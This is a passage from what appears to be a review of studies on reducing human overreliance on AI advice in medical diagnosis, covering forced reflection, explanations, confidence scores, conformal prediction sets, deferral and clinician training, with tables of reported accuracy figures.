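| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | AI shown immediately | Forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right on questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
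| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forced reflection reduced overreliance, but workers still did much worse than people without AI on questions the AI got wrong. Their overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the totals imply that workers' accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%. The teams did better than people without AI but stayed well below the AI's 75% accuracy.

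Workers rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64). They also liked and trusted these designs slightly less, though these differences could be due to chance. Across the experiment, people who liked and trusted the AI less did better when it was wrong. People who enjoy demanding thought seemed to benefit most on the score that also required choosing the best replacement, but on the simpler question in the table, they and the other participants improved by similar amounts.

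Doctors may tolerate such measures less well than people doing a 15-minute task. A 30-second wait on each of 100 scans would take 50 minutes of a radiologist's day. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can reduce performance. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give language models, cites findings that forcing functions can even worsen automation bias, and mentions alert fatigue among physicians.

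### Explanations that people can check

An explanation should help people notice when the AI is wrong. For *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer questions from the American law school admission test. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, which leaves more room for the team to outperform both. Workers with AI saw its answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation, such as highlighted phrases supporting the answer.

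Teams that saw only the AI's answer and confidence were more accurate than either the person or the AI alone on all three tasks. On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82%, the AI alone scored 84%, and these teams scored 89%. Teams that also saw highlighted phrases scored 88%. For the beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could easily see the AI's mistakes.

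Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the opposing answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then followed low-confidence advice less often, but their overall accuracy did not rise. Explanations written by a person did no better.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that such explanations fail because checking them takes as much effort as doing the task. In their experiments, 731 online workers chose which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI was right 80% of the time. Some workers saw only its chosen exit, and others also saw its route. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

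Highlighting the route did not clearly change overreliance in small and medium mazes but reduced it in the largest ones, which took the most effort to solve alone. Written directions did not help, probably because following them was also hard work. When the display turned the route blue after it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people in that group followed a wrong answer. Paying workers 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze also reduced overreliance. These experiments measured overreliance rather than complementarity, although highlighted routes raised total accuracy in the largest mazes.

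Few medical explanations contain an error as visible and decisive as a route through a wall. A heat map may highlight the right part of a lung even if the diagnosis is wrong. Clinicians also followed a biased AI whose heat maps highlighted plainly irrelevant features, so making an error visible may not be enough if people don't know how to interpret it.

A language model's cited sources are easier to check than a heat map. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, the model was right on 93% of the questions where most of the physicians rating it thought a source supported its answer, but only 66% of the others. Apparent support was therefore a good reason to trust the model, though it also led physicians to accept some wrong answers. The study's counts imply that the model alone would have been right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so the physicians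 who used it achieved augmentation but not complementarity. Every physician saw the citations, so the study can't show how they would have done without them.

The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found better diagnostic performance in 23 of 34 studies of explainable AI. But many studies compared clinicians before and after they received AI help, so the improvement may have come from the AI's answer rather than its explanation.

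*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) showed people the AI's answer before its explanation. Accuracy rose to 49.8% after people saw the answer, still far below the 76% the researchers gave as the AI's past accuracy. The explanation then raised people's confidence but not their accuracy. *AI Consilium* cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations increased physicians' agreement with the diagnoses shown, even though the explanations contained significant errors.

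### Showing how sure the AI is

In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, human-AI teams outperformed both people alone and the AI alone when people saw the AI's confidence, but the tasks were everyday ones at which people were about as good as the AI.

*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) tested confidence scores in breast cancer diagnosis with an AI that was right about 80% of the time. Participants agreed with the AI less and took longer when its confidence was low. Their performance fell slightly when its confidence was high, possibly because they followed its mistakes. Overall, responding to the scores did not reliably improve diagnosis.

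In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed an AI's outlines of diseased areas on MRI scans. Seeing the AI's uncertainty raised their trust from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and cut the average review from 45 to 39 seconds. The time saved is useful, but greater trust helps only if physicians still correct bad outlines.

### Offering a set of possible diagnoses

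An unsure AI can also list several diagnoses instead of naming one. A method called conformal prediction builds this list, or prediction set, so that it contains the correct diagnosis at a chosen rate. Suppose that a hospital wants a rate of 90% and has 99 past patients with known diagnoses whom the AI did not train on. It could build the sets as follows:

1. For each past patient, subtract the AI's probability for the correct diagnosis from 1. If the AI gave the correct diagnosis 70%, the score is 0.30. A high score means that the AI did badly.
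2. Sort the 99 scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th. Suppose it is 0.85.
3. For a new patient, list every diagnosis with a score of 0.85 or less, which means every diagnosis to which the AI gives at least 15%.

If the AI gives a new patient a 55% chance of pneumonia, 25% of heart failure, 12% of a blood clot and 8% of asthma, the set contains pneumonia and heart failure. If it gives pneumonia 95%, the set contains only pneumonia.

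The method works because a new patient from the same population is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 places in the ranking of scores. The correct diagnosis therefore has a 90% chance of scoring no higher than the 90th past patient's. This holds even if the AI is poorly calibrated. But raising that chance requires larger sets of diagnoses, as *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) explains, and a long list is less useful to a doctor.

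The 90% is also an average over many possible samples of past patients. With a sample of only 99 patients, one hospital's true rate could easily be anywhere from about 83% to 95%. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that the guarantee may encourage clinicians to rely on samples that are too small. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared the sets with experts' own lists for cervical cell samples and found that the sets can also contain implausible diagnoses.

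Straitouri and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, proposed requiring the expert to choose from the AI's set of possible answers, so that the expert doesn't have to judge when to trust the AI. Simulations suggested that this requirement could raise experts' accuracy. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the proposal is a form of deferral, because the doctor must accept the AI's answer if the set contains only one and decides alone if it contains both.

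*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) tested this strict rule on people against a lenient version that allowed answers outside the set. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) reports that people using the lenient version sometimes found a correct answer that the set had missed, but more often gave a wrong answer when the set contained the correct one. This favours the strict rule, although it still lets people choose a wrong answer within the set.

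*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) also reports experimental evidence that people can use the sets effectively. The benefit for doctors is less certain. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that experts may know things the AI doesn't, and that researchers still don't clearly understand how sets affect decisions compared with other ways of showing uncertainty. If a patient with a fever has just returned from a country with malaria and the AI doesn't know this, the doctor should be able to add malaria to the set. Under the strict rule, the team can never be right more often than the set contains the correct diagnosis.

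### Hiding doubtful advice

Another way to prevent overreliance is to hide advice that is probably wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians treating patients in written cases of sudden breathing failure. An AI gave separate predictions for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. For some clinicians, the researchers replaced predictions that were probably wrong with the message that "the model defers to you". The table covers only these predictions, about 11% of which were right.

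| Treatment decisions | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatment withheld | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unnecessary treatment given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions eliminated the extra unnecessary treatment, but clinicians still withheld needed treatment about as often as when they saw wrong advice. They may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. Or the predictions still on the screen may have drawn their attention to other diagnoses. The researchers selected the hidden predictions because they were wrong, so the results cannot show complementarity.

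This casts doubt on simulations of deferral, which assume that when the AI defers, clinicians decide as they would without it. The problem may be smaller if the AI defers on the whole case, because the clinician then can't compare a missing prediction for one diagnosis with a visible prediction for another. A hospital could therefore hide all the predictions for a patient whenever it hides one, but it would lose some good advice.

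The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to hide, but a real system would also have to recognise its own errors without knowing the diagnoses. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), reviewers judged that a language model should have declined to answer 38 medical questions, but it declined only five.

### Training and feedback

Clinicians could use advice better if they learned where a particular AI fails. In an exploratory analysis, Jabbour and colleagues compared 78 clinicians who had used decision-support tools at work with 181 who had not. Wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 9 points among the experienced users and by 12 points among the others. Hiding the predictions restored all 9 points for the experienced users but only 3 of the 12 for the others.

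The experienced users were older and more likely to be physicians. Their profession does not obviously explain their full recovery, because physicians as a whole lost 10 points and recovered only 2. But the researchers did not design the study to compare these groups, and people who understand AI better may also be more likely to use it.

Clinical experience may also matter. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested 20 radiology residents on breast images. The odds of following a wrong AI estimate were about a tenth as high for advanced residents as for early-stage residents. Advanced residents were also more confident in the AI's correct estimates, so they were not simply more sceptical. This difference reflects general radiology training, and it doesn't show that teaching residents about the AI could produce the same skill.

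Feedback on the correct diagnosis is a more direct way to teach this. Workers in Bansal and colleagues' experiment were told the correct answer after every question, and with the AI's help they outperformed both people working alone and the AI alone. But the experiment had no group without feedback, so it can't confirm the link between feedback and better results that Berger and colleagues found.

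Everyday work may give clinicians too little feedback to learn from. A clinician who reads 100 cases with an AI that is right 95% of the time will see only about five of its errors, and may never learn the correct diagnosis for some of them. A training set could include more errors, but clinicians might then expect the AI to fail more often than it does.

The AI's agreement is also a poor substitute for the correct answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents who reread mammograms with AI changed their confidence in 19.2% of readings, usually upwards, but changed their rating in only 9.7%. Some of the added confidence may have come just from seeing the mammograms a second time.

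### The changes compared

The table gives the main experiment on each change. Some experiments measured overall performance without separating good advice from bad.

| Change and experiment | Failure it targets | People tested | With right advice | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committing first (Fogliato and colleagues) | Anchoring on the AI | 19 veterinary radiologists | Slightly less accurate (94% instead of 96%) | Slightly more accurate (66% instead of 62%) |
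| Structured first or second opinion (Everett and colleagues) | Poor prompting and anchoring | 70 doctors | Not separated; total score rose | Not separated |
| Forced reflection (Buçinca and colleagues) | Accepting advice without thinking | 199 online workers | Less accurate (about 67% instead of 72%) | Followed less often (48% instead of 64%) |
| Explaining the AI's answer (Bansal and colleagues) | Failing to notice errors | 1,626 online workers recruited | More accurate | Less accurate on two of three tasks |
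| Explanations that are easy to check (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | Effort of checking | 731 online workers | Not separated; total accuracy rose in the hardest mazes | Followed less often in the hardest mazes |
| Confidence scores (*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*) | Trusting all advice equally | Participants diagnosing breast cancer | Not separated; agreement fell when confidence was low | Not separated |
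| Choosing only from a prediction set (*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*) | Misjudging when to trust the AI | Participants in a large experiment | Cannot reject a set that contains the answer | Cannot correct a set that omits the answer |
| Hiding wrong predictions (Jabbour and colleagues) | Overreliance | 259 clinicians | Not separated | More accurate than when shown (55% against 50%), but needed treatment still withheld more often than without AI |
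| More clinical training (*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*) | Not recognising errors | 20 radiology residents | More confident in the AI | Followed much less often |
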